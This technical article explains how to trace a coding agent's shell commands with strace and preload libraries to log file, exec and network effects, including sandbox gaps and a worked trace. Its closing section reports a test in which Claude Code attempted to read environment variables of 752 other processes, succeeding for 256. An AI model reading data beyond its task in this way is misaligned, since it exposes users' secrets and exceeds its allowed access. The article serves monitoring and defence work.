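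- GNU make normally uses `posix_spawn` in recent versions, though whoever builds `make` can turn this off.
- Go's standard library passes the same two flags to `clone` when a Go program runs a command.
- Python's `subprocess` module has called `vfork` on Linux since version 3.10, unless the child has to do something that is unsafe in shared memory, such as run Python code before the exec.
- gcc used `vfork` in Levin's 2011 test, which is how the bug with the options came to light.

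bash generally uses an ordinary fork. Versions and build settings vary, so the surest way to find out what a given tool does is to trace it and look for `vfork` or CLONE_VFORK. The difference matters most to people who write their own tracers. A tracer tested only on simple shell commands may never meet a vfork event until an agent runs a build.

#### How tracers have failed on vfork

A tracer can hang if it waits for the wrong process. A bug report describes this happening in truss, FreeBSD's system call tracer. truss waited for `vfork` to return so that it could read the child's ID and start a second truss to trace the child. But the child had stopped at its first system call and couldn't continue until the second truss let it, and `vfork` couldn't return until the child ran. A ptrace tracer that waits only for the parent after a vfork event will hang in the same way, which is why strace's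 loop waits for any tracee.

strace once got around the problem by changing the program's behaviour. A patch from July 2008, strace's *GNU/Linux -f now works as -f -F instead*, shows the code that did it. When a tracee called `vfork`, strace swapped the system call number for that of `fork`, which it could follow. Until then strace had done so only if the user gave the `-F` option as well, and the patch made it part of `-f`. The swap gave the child a copy of the memory, so the parent no longer waited, and anything the child wrote was lost to the parent.

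strace has also had trouble following programs built for a different processor mode. Hecox's bug report, *64-bit strace cannot follow 32-bit vfork*, describes one such failure in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 5. Red Hat closed the report in January 2009 with a corrected package.

### When the exec fails

A child can also fail to become another program. Suppose that a script in the project uses `posix_spawnp`, the form of `posix_spawn` that searches the usual program directories, to start `clang-format`, which this machine doesn't have. The trace might show:

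```
28130 clone3({flags=CLONE_VM|CLONE_VFORK, ...} <unfinished ...>
28131 execve("/usr/local/bin/clang-format", ...) = -1 ENOENT (No such file or directory)
28131 execve("/usr/bin/clang-format", ...) = -1 ENOENT (No such file or directory)
28131 exit_group(127) = ?
28130 <... clone3 resumed>) = 28131
28131 +++ exited with 127 +++
```

The call that created the process succeeded even though the program never ran, so an effect log should record a program start only for an exec that returned zero. This rule also handles the more common case in which the program is missing from the first few directories searched but present in a later one, because only the last exec returns zero.

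The script still has to get the error if the start fails. The child shares the parent's memory, so glibc has the child store the error number there before it exits, and `posix_spawnp` returns that number in the parent. No system call passes the number to the parent, so the trace does not show how the parent got it. After an ordinary fork, the same write would change only the child's copy of the memory, so programs that fork usually report the error through a pipe, and the trace shows a `write` and a `read`. Strace's old trick of turning `vfork` into `fork` was therefore risky, because a program that checked its own memory for the error would find none and continue as if the start had worked.

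The `-z` option keeps only successful calls, so the two failed execs disappear from the log. The process still appears, but its exit with status 127 is the only hint of what went wrong.

### When the child changes directory first

Programs often start a command in another directory. The child changes directory with `chdir` and then execs, and the new program inherits the directory. If a Python script runs `subprocess.run(["rm", "config.ini"], cwd="old")`, the trace would contain something like this:

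```
28140 vfork( <unfinished ...>
28141 chdir("old") = 0
28141 execve("/usr/bin/rm", ["rm", "config.ini"], ...) = 0
28140 <... vfork resumed>) = 28141
28141 unlinkat(AT_FDCWD, "config.ini", 0) = 0
```

The deleted file is `old/config.ini`. Ignoring the `chdir` line would make it look as if the project's main configuration file had been deleted, when it is still there. Assigning the `chdir` to the parent, because the line falls inside the parent's call, would identify this deletion correctly but wrongly place every later relative path in the Python script under `old`.

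vfork shares memory between parent and child, but each has its own current directory and its own table of open files. A program that calls `clone` directly can share those too, with the flags CLONE_FS and CLONE_FILES, and threads normally do. To resolve relative paths, a log reader has to do the following:

1. Start with the directory in which the application ran the command.
2. Give each new process its creator's directory at the moment of the creating call.
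3. Apply each successful `chdir` or `fchdir` to the process that made it, and to any process with which it shares a directory through CLONE_FS.
4. Keep the directory across an exec.

Step 2 must use the directory the creator was in when the creating call started, because after an ordinary fork the parent may change directory before the child's first line appears.

The `-y` option prints the current directory wherever AT_FDCWD appears. In the example, it would print the full path of `old` in the `unlinkat` line. Older calls such as `rename` have no directory argument. `sed` used one of these calls to replace `config.ini`, so the reader still needs the current directory to know which `config.ini` it was.

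### Writing to memory that parent and child share

An ordinary trace only reads the tracee's memory. Some tracers also write to it, and after a vfork, anything they write to the child's memory also changes the parent's.

strace itself used to be one of these tracers. Before it relied on the kernel's options, it followed forks by changing the program's arguments so that the kernel would attach the child, or by planting a breakpoint, an instruction that stops the thread, in the program's memory. A forked child received its own copy of the breakpoint, and strace had to remove it from parent and child separately. After a vfork there would be only one copy. A debugger that removes its breakpoints from a vfork child, so that the child can run undisturbed, removes them from the parent too and has to put them back once the child has exec'd.

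Suppose that someone builds a tracer to send every compiler start through a wrapper, and that the program starting the compiler is `make`:

1. `make` creates a child with CLONE_VFORK. The child enters `execve` with the address of the text `/usr/bin/cc`, which lies in `make`'s memory.
2. At the entry stop, the tracer overwrites the text with `/opt/log/cc`, the path of the wrapper.
3. The exec succeeds. The child now has new memory, and `make` wakes up.
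4. `make` continues with `/opt/log/cc` in place of its own text. If it uses that text again, in a message or to start another compiler, it uses the wrong path.

The tracer can't restore the altered text through the child, because a write to the child's memory now lands in the wrapper program. It can restore the text through `make`'s thread ID at the vfork-done event, while that thread is still stopped, but another thread of `make` might have read the altered text by then. If the exec fails, the child still shares `make`'s memory, and the tracer can restore the text at the exit stop.

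A safer design leaves the original text unchanged. The tracer writes the new path to unused memory and changes the register that holds the path's address. The registers belong to the child, so this doesn't affect `make`.

When strace's `--inject` option is used to test a vfork child, its effect on the parent depends on the setting. `error=` makes a call fail by changing its number and result in the child's registers, so the parent's memory doesn't change. `poke_enter` writes to memory, which the child shares with its parent, so using it on the child's calls may also change the parent's data.

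## Static binaries and the limits of watching system calls

The test program in the example command, `check`, is a static binary. strace records its system calls like those of any other program. Another method, which logs file changes with less overhead, records none of them because it relies on a library that static binaries never load.

### Logging from inside the program

Most Linux programs open and rename files by calling functions such as `fopen` and `rename` in the C library, a separate file that many programs share. The program's file has a PT_INTERP entry that names the dynamic loader. At exec, the kernel maps the program and the loader into memory and starts the loader first. The loader then loads the shared libraries and connects each function name to the first library that defines it.

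The environment variable LD_PRELOAD changes that order. The loader puts the libraries listed there ahead of all the others, so if one of them defines `rename`, the program calls that version. A logging library can log the arguments, call the real `rename` and return the result. Child processes normally inherit the variable, so the loader adds the library to them too.

The tool described in *fsatrace* uses this technique, mainly to work out which files each step of a build depends on. It could log the example like this:

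```
fsatrace rwmd effects.txt -- bash -c "sed -i 's/8080/9090/' config.ini; make test | tee test.log"
```

The letters select reads, writes, moves and deletions. When `sed` replaces the configuration file, the output gets a line like `m|config.ini|sedK2vQ9f` (directories omitted here). The destination comes before the source, the reverse of the order in `rename`. The README describes `r` lines as files opened for writing and `w` lines as files opened for reading, which contradicts its own list of options. Running a known command before writing a parser would show which description is right.

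A preloaded library adds little overhead because the logging code runs in the thread that made the call, so the kernel doesn't have to stop that thread twice and switch to another process each time. Google's Fuchsia project keeps its own version of one such tool, fsatrace, for builds with over 200,000 steps, hundreds of which can run at once (Fuchsia, *fsatrace*). In *A benchmark suite and performance analysis of user-space provenance collectors*, Grayson, Aguilar and colleagues (2024) ran fsatrace and strace on the same programs to compare their overhead.

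### Why the static test program is missing

Suppose that `check` writes its results to `results.txt`. With fsatrace around the command, the following happens:

1. `make` creates a child, which calls exec on `./check`. The environment still contains LD_PRELOAD.
2. The kernel reads the file, finds no PT_INTERP entry and starts `check` directly.
3. Because no loader runs, nothing acts on LD_PRELOAD. The variable is just unused text in the program's memory.
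4. `check` calls `fopen`. The linker copied that function into the program when `make` built it, so the call goes to the program's own copy.
5. That copy puts the number of the `openat` call in a register and enters the kernel, which creates the file. fsatrace's output has no line for it.

In a preload log, this looks the same as a program that changed nothing. Some libraries do report the start of each process. The one in BuildXL, Microsoft's build engine, uses a function that the loader runs as soon as it has loaded the library, as *Report new process when is dynamically loaded* shows. That function never runs for `check` either. The exec may still appear in the log if the library also replaces the exec functions in `make`.

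The log can have a gap in the middle of the command tree. If `check` starts a shell and passes on its environment, the loader preloads the library into the shell, and logging resumes there.

With strace, step 5 is different. The kernel stops the thread when it enters `openat`, whichever code made the request, and the trace contains:

```
28122 openat(AT_FDCWD, "results.txt", O_WRONLY|O_CREAT|O_TRUNC, 0666) = 3
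```

### Go programs and missing function names

Coding agents often run Go programs, because many command-line developer tools are written in Go. On Linux, Go's standard library normally makes system calls directly instead of going through the C library. A Go program with no C code is usually also a static binary, so a preloaded library misses its system calls for both reasons.

Some Go programs use the C library, often just to look up host names. They have a PT_INTERP entry, so the loader runs and preloads the logging library as usual. But when the program writes a file, Go's code makes the system calls directly, so the library's version of `open` never runs. The log then shows that the library loaded correctly but contains no writes. strace records the writes because it doesn't depend on which library the program uses.

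crashtestdev's post *hooking syscalls without a kernel driver* gives static Go programs as one reason its build tool uses eBPF (small programs that run inside the kernel) instead of LD_PRELOAD on Linux. The post also describes Rust programs as static by default, which is too broad. On the usual Linux targets, Rust programs include their Rust libraries but still load the shared C library, so preloading generally works.

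Even in an ordinary program, a preloaded library catches only calls to the functions its developers thought to wrap. The C library has many functions for opening a file, including `open`, `open64`, `openat`, `fopen` and `fopen64`, and Gentoo Linux's package-building sandbox has a wrapper for each of these. These functions use only a few system calls, which a tracer catches directly.

The function names also change. After an update to the GNU C library, BuildXL's library had to switch to different functions for reading file information (Gunasekara, 2022, *Remove libc functions obsolete after glibc 2.33*). In 2023, Gentoo added wrappers for functions that have different names in musl, a smaller C library.

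Preloading has one advantage over tracing: a library inside the process can replace functions that don't involve the kernel, such as the one a program calls to encrypt a message, and log the message before it is encrypted. A tracer records only the encrypted bytes sent to the network.

### Tools that use both

Some tools preload a library into ordinary programs and use ptrace for the rest. The best documented is Gentoo's sandbox, which stops package builds from changing files outside their own directory. Gentoo's *Sandbox* explains that the preloaded library checks each file operation, logs forbidden ones and returns an error. The sandbox runs static binaries and set-user-ID programs under ptrace instead.

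The sandbox has to choose before the new program starts, and it does so in its replacement for the exec functions. In Frysinger (2012), in *proj/sandbox:master commit in*, that code opens the program's file and reads its header. With later additions, the check works roughly like this:

```
before running a program file:
    if it has a PT_INTERP entry
       and doesn't export certain C library memory functions:
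        rely on the preloaded library
    else if ptrace is unavailable:
        print a warning and run the program unmonitored
    else:
        fork
        child:  ask to be traced, stop, then exec the program
        parent: trace the child and exit with its status
```

The check has no rule for Go programs that use the C library. They have a PT_INTERP entry, so the sandbox would normally rely on preloading and miss the files they write.

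Reading the header is quick, but searching for the exported memory functions was fragile. Program files don't record how many symbols they contain, so the sandbox guessed the end of the symbol list from the position of the next table. Frysinger fixed a crash on one type of program file in 2016, and Sergei Trofimovich fixed another crash in 2019, on files produced by LLVM's linker, lld.

The sandbox checks whether ptrace is available by making a ptrace request for a process that doesn't exist. The error "no such process" means that ptrace works, and "not implemented" means that it doesn't. QEMU's user-mode emulation, which runs programs built for another type of processor, typically returns "not implemented". An agent in an emulated container may therefore be unable to use strace either.

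Switching to ptrace at exec caused a problem with `vfork`. Trofimovich (2021), in *proj/sandbox:master commit in*, describes a program that called `vfork` and then ran `ldconfig`, a static system tool. Between the two calls, while the child was still using its parent's memory, the sandbox forked and began tracing, which `vfork` doesn't allow. He fixed this by making the sandbox's `vfork` an ordinary fork, much as strace once did. This is less risky than strace's version, because glibc's `posix_spawn`, which needs the shared memory to report errors, doesn't call the `vfork` function.

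According to the source code published by Gentoo, the ptrace part of the sandbox starts a separate tracer for every new process and hands the child over to it. The new tracer isn't an ancestor of that child, so Yama's default setting forbids the handover for ordinary users. The sandbox then prints a warning and lets the child run untraced. If the child runs another static program, the sandbox doesn't monitor it with either method. strace avoids this because a single process traces the whole tree.

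A user on Gentoo's bug tracker tried to get around restrictions on ptrace by giving bash the right to trace any process. The loader then stopped preloading the sandbox library into bash, because it limits LD_PRELOAD for programs with extra privileges.

BuildXL leaves more of the decision to use ptrace to its configuration. The code in Gunasekara (2024), *Add support for parsing argv on exec in ptrace sandbox*, has one setting that enables a ptrace tracer, another that enables it unconditionally, and a function that checks whether a particular program path must use ptrace. The change makes the tracer log each program's arguments, which it copies piece by piece from the traced process's memory. BuildXL stores them in a field meant for a file path, so it cuts off long compiler commands.

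ADMIN's *Hidden Treasures* (2022) describes the same combination of preloading and ptrace in libiotrace, a library for finding slow file operations in scientific programs. Its developers added ptrace to cover static programs too.

For an effect log, using ptrace alone is simpler than combining the methods. Every program goes through the same tracer, so a wrong guess about a program file can't leave a gap in the log. The main reason to combine them is speed.

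### 32-bit programs

A 64-bit Linux system can usually run 32-bit programs as well. An agent might encounter one in an old vendor tool, or create one by passing `-m32` to gcc. The loader can't load a 64-bit library into a 32-bit program, so a preloaded library needs a separate version for each. Gentoo's sandbox package therefore builds the library separately for each type of program the system supports.

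ptrace can stop a 32-bit program without a second build of the tracer, but the tracer has to interpret the calls differently. The call numbers differ, and so do the registers. On Intel and AMD machines, the first argument of a 64-bit call is in the register `rdi`, while a 32-bit call has it in `ebx`. BuildXL's 2024 code looks up arguments in the 64-bit registers, so it would read the wrong values from a 32-bit program. Gentoo's tracer selects a table of call numbers after each exec. That works for ordinary programs, though not for a 64-bit program that makes an occasional call through the 32-bit route.

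strace handles 32-bit programs on 64-bit Intel, AMD and ARM machines, but decoding them fully is an optional feature, which depends on what was available when someone built strace. According to *strace(1)*, the output of `strace -V` shows whether a build has it:

| Feature in `strace -V` | What strace does with 32-bit programs |
|---|---|
| `m32-mpers` | Traces and properly decodes them |
| `no-m32-mpers` | Traces them but can't properly decode them |
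| Neither | Decoding them doesn't apply to this type of processor |

The difference matters mostly for calls that pass a structure, a group of values stored together in memory. Pointers take up four bytes in a 32-bit program and eight in a 64-bit one, so the structure's fields can be in different places. For example, `sendmsg`, which sends network data, can pass the destination address through a pointer inside a structure. File names are plain text in both, so `rename` and `unlink` lines should still be readable.

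An strace filter matches a call by its name in the traced program's own set of system calls. A 32-bit program may use `truncate64` and `chown32` where a 64-bit program uses `truncate` and `chown`, so the filter `-e trace=truncate,chown` misses the 32-bit variants. The category `%file` covers calls that take a file name, including these variants. Adding `@32` to a call's name, as in `openat@32`, selects only its 32-bit version.

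### Changes without a call of their own

ptrace can report a change only if the program asks the kernel to make it. Programs mostly write to files with `write` and similar calls, but they can also map a file into memory with `mmap` and change it by storing values there. Some linkers produce their output this way. If the linker in the example did, its part of the trace might look like this:

```
28121 openat(AT_FDCWD, "check", O_RDWR|O_CREAT|O_TRUNC, 0777) = 4
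28121 ftruncate(4, 871264) = 0
28121 mmap(NULL, 871264, PROT_READ|PROT_WRITE, MAP_SHARED, 4, 0) = 0x7f2c5a400000
28121 close(4) = 0
28121 munmap(0x7f2c5a400000, 871264) = 0
```

`ftruncate` sets the file's size, and `mmap` maps its contents into the linker's memory. The linker then writes the whole program there, but these writes don't appear in the trace. When the linker first touches a part of the mapping, the processor passes control to the kernel, which supplies the memory. This is a page fault rather than a system call, so ptrace doesn't stop the thread. The kernel copies the changed memory to disk later.

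strace's `--write` option can't show the data, since none of it passes through a `write` call. `close` doesn't mark the end of the changes either, because the mapping stays usable until `munmap`, an exec or the end of the process. If the process forks, the child inherits the mapping and can alter the file without making any call that refers to it.

The file still appears in the log, though. The kernel allows shared, writable mappings only for files that the program opened for both reading and writing, so the log contains an `openat` line with the file's name and `O_RDWR`. An effect log should list such a file as possibly changed, even if no `write` follows. Comparing checksums from before and after the command would show whether the contents differ.

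Writes to a mapping change the underlying file only if the mapping is shared (`MAP_SHARED`). Every dynamically linked program maps parts of its libraries with `PROT_WRITE` and `MAP_PRIVATE`, which gives it a private copy and leaves the file unchanged. A log reader that counted every writable mapping as a file modification would report that `sed` had modified the C library.

Programs can submit file and network operations through io_uring, a set of queues in memory shared with the kernel. These operations don't appear as separate calls in the trace. The trace also omits work that a command hands to a process outside the command tree, such as a background service that was already running.

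## What to record for each command, with a worked trace

An effect log can leave out writes. A program needs a descriptor opened for writing before it can write to a file or make a shared, writable mapping of it, so the open call and its flags are enough to identify the file in either case. A program may open a file once and write to it thousands of times, so leaving out `write` calls makes the log much shorter and keeps copies of the data out of it. The exception is a descriptor that the command inherits. If the application connects the shell's standard output directly to a file, no call in the trace names that file, but the application already knows which one it is.

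### The calls to keep

| Effect | System calls |
|---|---|
| File created or opened for changes | `open`, `openat`, `openat2` and `creat`, if the flags include O_WRONLY, O_RDWR, O_CREAT or O_TRUNC |
| File cut or extended to a given length | `truncate`, `ftruncate` |
| File renamed, perhaps replacing another | `rename`, `renameat`, `renameat2` |
| File or directory deleted | `unlink`, `unlinkat`, `rmdir` |
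| New link, directory or special file | `link`, `symlink`, `mkdir`, `mknod` and their `at` forms |
| Permissions, owner, timestamps or extended attributes changed | `chmod`, `chown`, `utimensat`, `setxattr`, `removexattr` and their variants |
| Program started | `execve`, `execveat` |
| Network connection opened | `connect` |
| No effect on disk, but needed to read the rest | `chdir`, `fchdir`, `chroot`, `fork`, `vfork`, `clone`, `clone3` |

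strace selects calls by name and can't select them by flag. The trace will therefore contain every open, and the program that reads it has to drop the read-only ones. The flags don't always show whether a file is new. O_CREAT with O_EXCL makes the call fail if the file already exists, so a successful call proves that the file is new. `tee` uses O_CREAT with O_TRUNC, and its call looks the same whether it created `test.log` or emptied an old one.

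Attribute changes need their own entries because `fchmod` and `fchown` also work on a descriptor opened only for reading.

`connect` covers most network use, but some UDP programs send data with `sendto` without connecting first. Tracing `sendto` would record those messages, but it would also copy the start of every message into the log. The log should also include connections to Unix sockets, which link processes on the same machine. `docker build`, for example, passes its work to a background service over such a socket, and the connection may be the only sign of that work in the trace. akawashiro's *straceprof*, a tool that draws a timeline of a build from strace's exec and exit lines, recommends `podman` for tracing container builds because it doesn't rely on a service.

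The table leaves out privileged operations and signals sent to other processes. If the agent runs as root in a container, `mount` and `umount2` are worth adding.

### Why `%file` is the wrong filter

strace's `%file` class looks like a shortcut, but it is both too wide and too narrow. strace's *syscallent n32*, the call table for one type of program on 64-bit MIPS processors, gives each call letter codes for its classes. A header in Android's copy of strace defines them: TF stands for file, TD for descriptor and TN for network.

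The TF calls include lookups such as `stat`, `access`, `readlink` and `getcwd`, which builds make in large numbers. The calls `fchmod`, `fchown`, `ftruncate` and `fchdir` take a descriptor instead of a name, so they have only the TD code and `%file` doesn't trace them. It doesn't trace `connect` either.

*ftruncate and using temporary files* includes a real trace of a program saving network settings. The program opened a configuration file for writing and received descriptor 20, then called `ftruncate(20, 0)`, which cut the file to zero length.

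With `%file`, only the open would appear. It has no `O_TRUNC` flag, so a reader would think the old contents might have survived, even though the second call discarded them. Missing an `fchdir` is worse, because the reader would then resolve every later relative path against the wrong directory. Adding `%desc` would log both calls, but also every `read`, `write`, `close` and `poll`.

### From relative names to full paths

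Most file names in a trace are relative, and the line may not show what they are relative to. When `rm -r build` deletes an object file, the call may be `unlinkat(4, "a.o", 0)`, where 4 is a descriptor for the directory. `rm` opened that directory read-only, so discarding all read-only opens from the log loses the record of where `a.o` was. Other programs call `unlink("a.o")`, in which case the file's location depends on the process's last directory change.

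The `-y` option handles the first case by printing the directory's path beside the 4. It also prints the current directory beside AT_FDCWD. *PR 194* (Métrich, 2021) proposed this feature because relative paths had made long traces painful to read, and strace's release notes list it in version 5.15, from December 2021. `-y` doesn't help with the plain `unlink`, so the reader still has to track each process's current directory.

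Joining the directory and the name doesn't always give the right path. If `build` is a symbolic link to `/srv/out`, then `build/../x` is `/srv/x`, but removing `build/..` as text would give `x` in the project. For a successful open, the reader can use the path that `-y` prints after the equals sign. For deletions and renames, it should resolve symbolic links in the directory part but not in the last part, because these calls act on a link itself, not the file it points to. It should do this soon after the command ends, before another command changes the links.

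### The command line

In the following command, `$log` is the trace file and `$cmd` is the string from the agent:

```
strace -f -o "$log" -ttt -s 4096 --decode-fds=path,socket -e signal=none \
  -e trace='/^open(at2?)?$,?creat,/truncate,/^rename,/^(un|sym)?link(at)?$,?rmdir,/^mk(dir|nod),/ch(mod|own|dir|root),/utime,/(set|remove)xattr,/^(execve|clone|v?fork$),connect' \
  bash -c "$cmd"
```

- `-f` follows child processes and puts all calls in one file in the order strace handled them. `-ff` would avoid split lines, but it would create ten files for the example and thousands for a large build. The order also matters when one process writes a file and another renames it.
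- `-o` keeps the trace out of the command's own output. The file should be outside the project, where the agent won't come across it and Git won't list it.
- `-ttt` puts the Unix time, in microseconds, on each line, so that the application can match effects to the times in the agent's session record.
- `-s 4096` raises the limit on printed strings from 32 bytes.
- `--decode-fds=path,socket` does what `-y` does and also prints the protocol of each socket.
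- `-e signal=none` removes the signal lines, mostly notices that a child has exited. The `+++ exited` lines remain.
- `-e trace=` holds the list from the table. A slash introduces a regular expression, so `/^rename` covers all three rename calls and any that Linux adds later. According to *strace(1)*, a question mark suppresses the error if no call matches. This makes the command more portable, since newer processor types lack some old calls such as `creat`.

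Without a seccomp filter, logging fewer system calls makes the log smaller but barely speeds up the command, because strace still stops the program at every call.

The command leaves out `-z`, which removes failed calls, because it would also remove most network connections. Many network programs use non-blocking sockets, for which `connect` returns the error EINPROGRESS while the connection is being set up, and strace counts that as a failure. The log reader can keep the EINPROGRESS calls and drop other failed calls itself. It may also be useful to keep calls that failed with EACCES, which show that a program tried something its permissions didn't allow.

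### Truncated strings, secrets and log size

The string limit applies to program arguments too. With the default, the trace of the example would begin like this:

```
28113 execve("/usr/bin/bash", ["bash", "-c", "sed -i 's/8080/9090/' config.ini"...], ...) = 0
```

The first 32 bytes happen to end after `config.ini`, so the line looks like a complete command followed by an ellipsis, and the build is missing.

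A higher limit also records more secrets. If the agent runs `curl` with the header `Authorization: Bearer` and a token, the default limit shows the token's first ten characters, while 4096 bytes will usually show all of it. Passwords in web addresses and `export` commands also end up in the log. strace prints only the number of environment variables unless the user adds `-v`, so an effect log should avoid that option.

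With common settings, other users of the machine can read the output file that strace creates. A stricter permission mask would fix that, but the traced command would inherit it. It is simpler to create an empty log before strace starts and make it readable only by its owner, since strace keeps the permissions of an existing file. If the application shows effects to the model, it should pass on the short list, not the raw trace, to keep the arguments out of the transcript.

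Jensen, Lilholm and Marchant (2023), in *Is it feasible to identify outputs of an arbitrary process at run time*, used strace to find the files that each job of a scientific workflow system had created. Their stress test created and deleted two million files and directories from several processes at once, producing eight million file events. strace recorded all of them in 1 to 2 GB of output, or roughly 125 to 250 bytes per event. An ordinary job produced about 0.5 MB. Jensen and colleagues deleted each trace as soon as they had extracted the file names. This also limits how long any secrets stay on disk, but it means nobody can check the extracted names against the trace later.

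The log of a command that never ends, such as a development server, can fill the disk. strace's `--syscall-limit` option detaches from all processes after a given number of recorded calls. The server keeps running, but strace no longer logs what it does.

### The example, line by line

The listings below show what the example command would typically produce, with the split lines already joined. They omit the timestamps, the AT_FDCWD arguments, most program arguments and the loading of shared libraries. The project is in `/home/dev/app`. The first part covers the shell and `sed`:

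```
28113 execve("/usr/bin/bash", ["bash", "-c", ...], ...) = 0
28113 openat("/dev/tty", O_RDWR|O_NONBLOCK) = -1 ENXIO (No such device or address)
28113 clone(flags=SIGCHLD) = 28114
28114 execve("/usr/bin/sed", ["sed", "-i", ...], ...) = 0
28114 openat("config.ini", O_RDONLY) = 3</home/dev/app/config.ini>
28114 openat("./sedK2vQ9f", O_RDWR|O_CREAT|O_EXCL, 0600) = 4</home/dev/app/sedK2vQ9f>
28114 fchmod(4</home/dev/app/sedK2vQ9f>, 0100644) = 0
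28114 fchown(4</home/dev/app/sedK2vQ9f>, 1000, 1000) = 0
28114 rename("./sedK2vQ9f", "config.ini") = 0
28114 +++ exited with 0 +++
```

bash first tries to open the terminal, which fails because the agent's shell doesn't have one. If it succeeded, the line would look like a change to a file, so the reader should ignore devices such as `/dev/tty` and `/dev/null`.

`sed` opens `config.ini` only for reading. It writes the new text to a separate file that only the owner can use, and O_EXCL guarantees that this file is new. The next two calls give it the permissions and owner of the original. Gordon (2019) fixed the permissions `sed` uses to create this file. The old setting could leave even the owner without access, and the later `fchmod` then failed on some file systems.

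Only the rename line shows a change to `config.ini`. *in place editing of files* (2011) contrasts this with Perl's `-i` option at the time, which deleted the original and then created a new file under the same name. The result is nearly the same, but a trace of Perl would contain a deletion and a creation instead of a rename.

If `sed` stops before the rename, it may leave the temporary file behind, and openSUSE's *sed temp delete.patch* adds code to delete it. `sed -i` can also fail when the user can write to the file but not to its directory. Osmond (2023) reported the message `couldn't open temporary file ./sed7hc859: Permission denied` in *Error*. In the trace, this would appear as a failed `openat` with no rename after it.

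The second part is the build and the test, which fails in this example:

```
28113 clone(flags=SIGCHLD) = 28115
28113 clone(flags=SIGCHLD) = 28116
28115 execve("/usr/bin/make", ["make", "test"], ...) = 0
28115 clone3({flags=CLONE_VM|CLONE_VFORK, ...}) = 28117
28117 execve("/usr/bin/cc", ["cc", "-static", "-o", "check", "check.c"], ...) = 0
28117 openat("/tmp/ccQ1f7Lm.s", O_RDWR|O_CREAT|O_EXCL, 0600) = 3</tmp/ccQ1f7Lm.s>
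28117 vfork() = 28118
28118 execve(".../cc1", ["cc1", ...], ...) = 0
28118 openat("/tmp/ccQ1f7Lm.s", O_WRONLY|O_CREAT|O_TRUNC, 0666) = 3</tmp/ccQ1f7Lm.s>
28117 openat("/tmp/ccT8xw2p.o", O_RDWR|O_CREAT|O_EXCL, 0600) = 3</tmp/ccT8xw2p.o>
28117 vfork() = 28119
28119 execve("/usr/bin/as", ["as", ...], ...) = 0
28119 openat("/tmp/ccT8xw2p.o", O_RDWR|O_CREAT|O_TRUNC, 0666) = 3</tmp/ccT8xw2p.o>
28117 vfork() = 28120
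28120 execve(".../collect2", ["collect2", ...], ...) = 0
28120 vfork() = 28121
28121 execve("/usr/bin/ld", ["ld", ...], ...) = 0
28121 openat("check", O_RDWR|O_CREAT|O_TRUNC, 0666) = 3</home/dev/app/check>
28121 chmod("check", 0755) = 0
28117 unlink("/tmp/ccT8xw2p.o") = 0
28117 unlink("/tmp/ccQ1f7Lm.s") = 0
28115 clone3({flags=CLONE_VM|CLONE_VFORK, ...}) = 28122
28122 execve("./check", ["./check"], ...) = 0
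28122 openat("results.txt", O_WRONLY|O_CREAT|O_TRUNC, 0666) = 3</home/dev/app/results.txt>
28122 +++ exited with 1 +++
28115 +++ exited with 2 +++
```

The gcc driver, 28117, creates each temporary file empty to reserve it. `cc1` then writes assembly code to the first, and the assembler translates it into machine code and writes that to the second. The linker combines the machine code with the C library to make `check`, and `chmod` makes `check` executable. The driver deletes both temporary files. The linker's wrapper, `collect2`, usually creates and deletes a few more, which the listing omits. `check` writes its results and exits with 1, and `make` reports the failure by exiting with 2.

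The last part is short, and in a real trace its first two lines would probably come somewhere among the compiler's:

```
28116 execve("/usr/bin/tee", ["tee", "test.log"], ...) = 0
28116 openat("test.log", O_WRONLY|O_CREAT|O_TRUNC, 0666) = 3</home/dev/app/test.log>
28116 +++ exited with 0 +++
28113 +++ exited with 0 +++
```

`tee` opens `test.log` and erases any earlier contents as soon as it starts, even if the build then fails on its first line.

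### From trace to effects

The log reader can reduce these lines by following each file through the command:

```
for each joined call that succeeded, in order:
    turn its names into full paths
    open for changes:       mark the path as written
                            (as created, if O_EXCL was set)
    rename a to b:          if this command created a: b was replaced by new data
                            else: a moved to b
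    delete p:               if this command created p: forget p
                            else: p was deleted
    change of attributes:   note it, unless this command created the file
    exec, connect:          add the program or address
```

For the example, this gives:

```
replaced  /home/dev/app/config.ini    by sed
written   /home/dev/app/check         by ld, mode 0755
written   /home/dev/app/results.txt   by check
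written   /home/dev/app/test.log      by tee
started   bash, sed, make, tee, cc, cc1, as, collect2, ld, check
failed    check (1), make (2)
network   none
```

The compiler's temporary files disappear from the list because the same command created and deleted them. If something had killed gcc halfway, the trace would have no `unlink` lines for them, and they would correctly stay on the list. The reader should keep a temporary file on the list if the command also ran it. Otherwise a command that downloads a script, runs it and deletes it would leave no record of the script.

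Text editors need more careful tracking. In one strace log, an editor saving a file called `foo` creates and deletes a test file called `4913`, renames `foo` to `foo~`, and then writes a new `foo`. If the editor then deletes the backup, applying the rules above gives a move from `foo` to `foo~`, a deletion of `foo~` and a write to `foo`. A better log reader would track `foo~` as the original `foo` and report a single replacement.

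### Two coding agents under strace

*Claude Code Attempted 752 /proc/\*/environ Reads. 256 Succeeded. Codex* describes a March 2026 test in which the security firm grith used strace to compare two whole coding agents. Claude Code 2.1.72 and OpenAI's Codex CLI 0.113.0 each got a fresh copy of a small Node.js web service and had to add input checks to the same request handler. Both did so correctly. strace 6.8 recorded five system calls (`openat`, `open`, `connect`, `execve` and `getdents64`, which lists directories) with `-f`, `-ttt` and `-s 512`.

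| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Unique files opened for reading | 2,779 | 303 |
| Files opened for writing | 10 | 20 |
| Of all these, files inside the project | 7 | 4 |
| Unique subprocesses | 14 | 25 |
| Duration | 17.9 s | 42.2 s |

grith sells a monitoring product for coding agents, with a free version and a paid tier, so it benefits if agents look risky. It did publish the test project and the analysis scripts, and it notes that most of Claude Code's reads were of its own plugins, settings and modules. It ran Claude Code twice, with results within 0.5% of each other, but on one task and one computer. Some of the numbers depend on that computer. Claude Code tried to open the environment variables of 752 running processes and succeeded for 256, which included the tester's browser and chat program.

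The counts of written files don't reliably show what changed, because the trace did not record renames or deletions. If an agent had run `sed -i` in this test, the log would have listed `sedK2vQ9f` as written and `config.ini` as only read. Something similar seems to have happened with Git. grith reports that Claude Code wrote files called `ORIG_HEAD.lock` in two plugin repositories. Git normally updates `ORIG_HEAD` by writing this lock file and renaming it, so the file that changed was probably `ORIG_HEAD`. The trace also did not record `chdir` or use `-y`, although strace 6.8 (March 2024, according to strace's *Releases*) could print directories. It is therefore hard to tell whether relative names in the log refer to files inside or outside the project.

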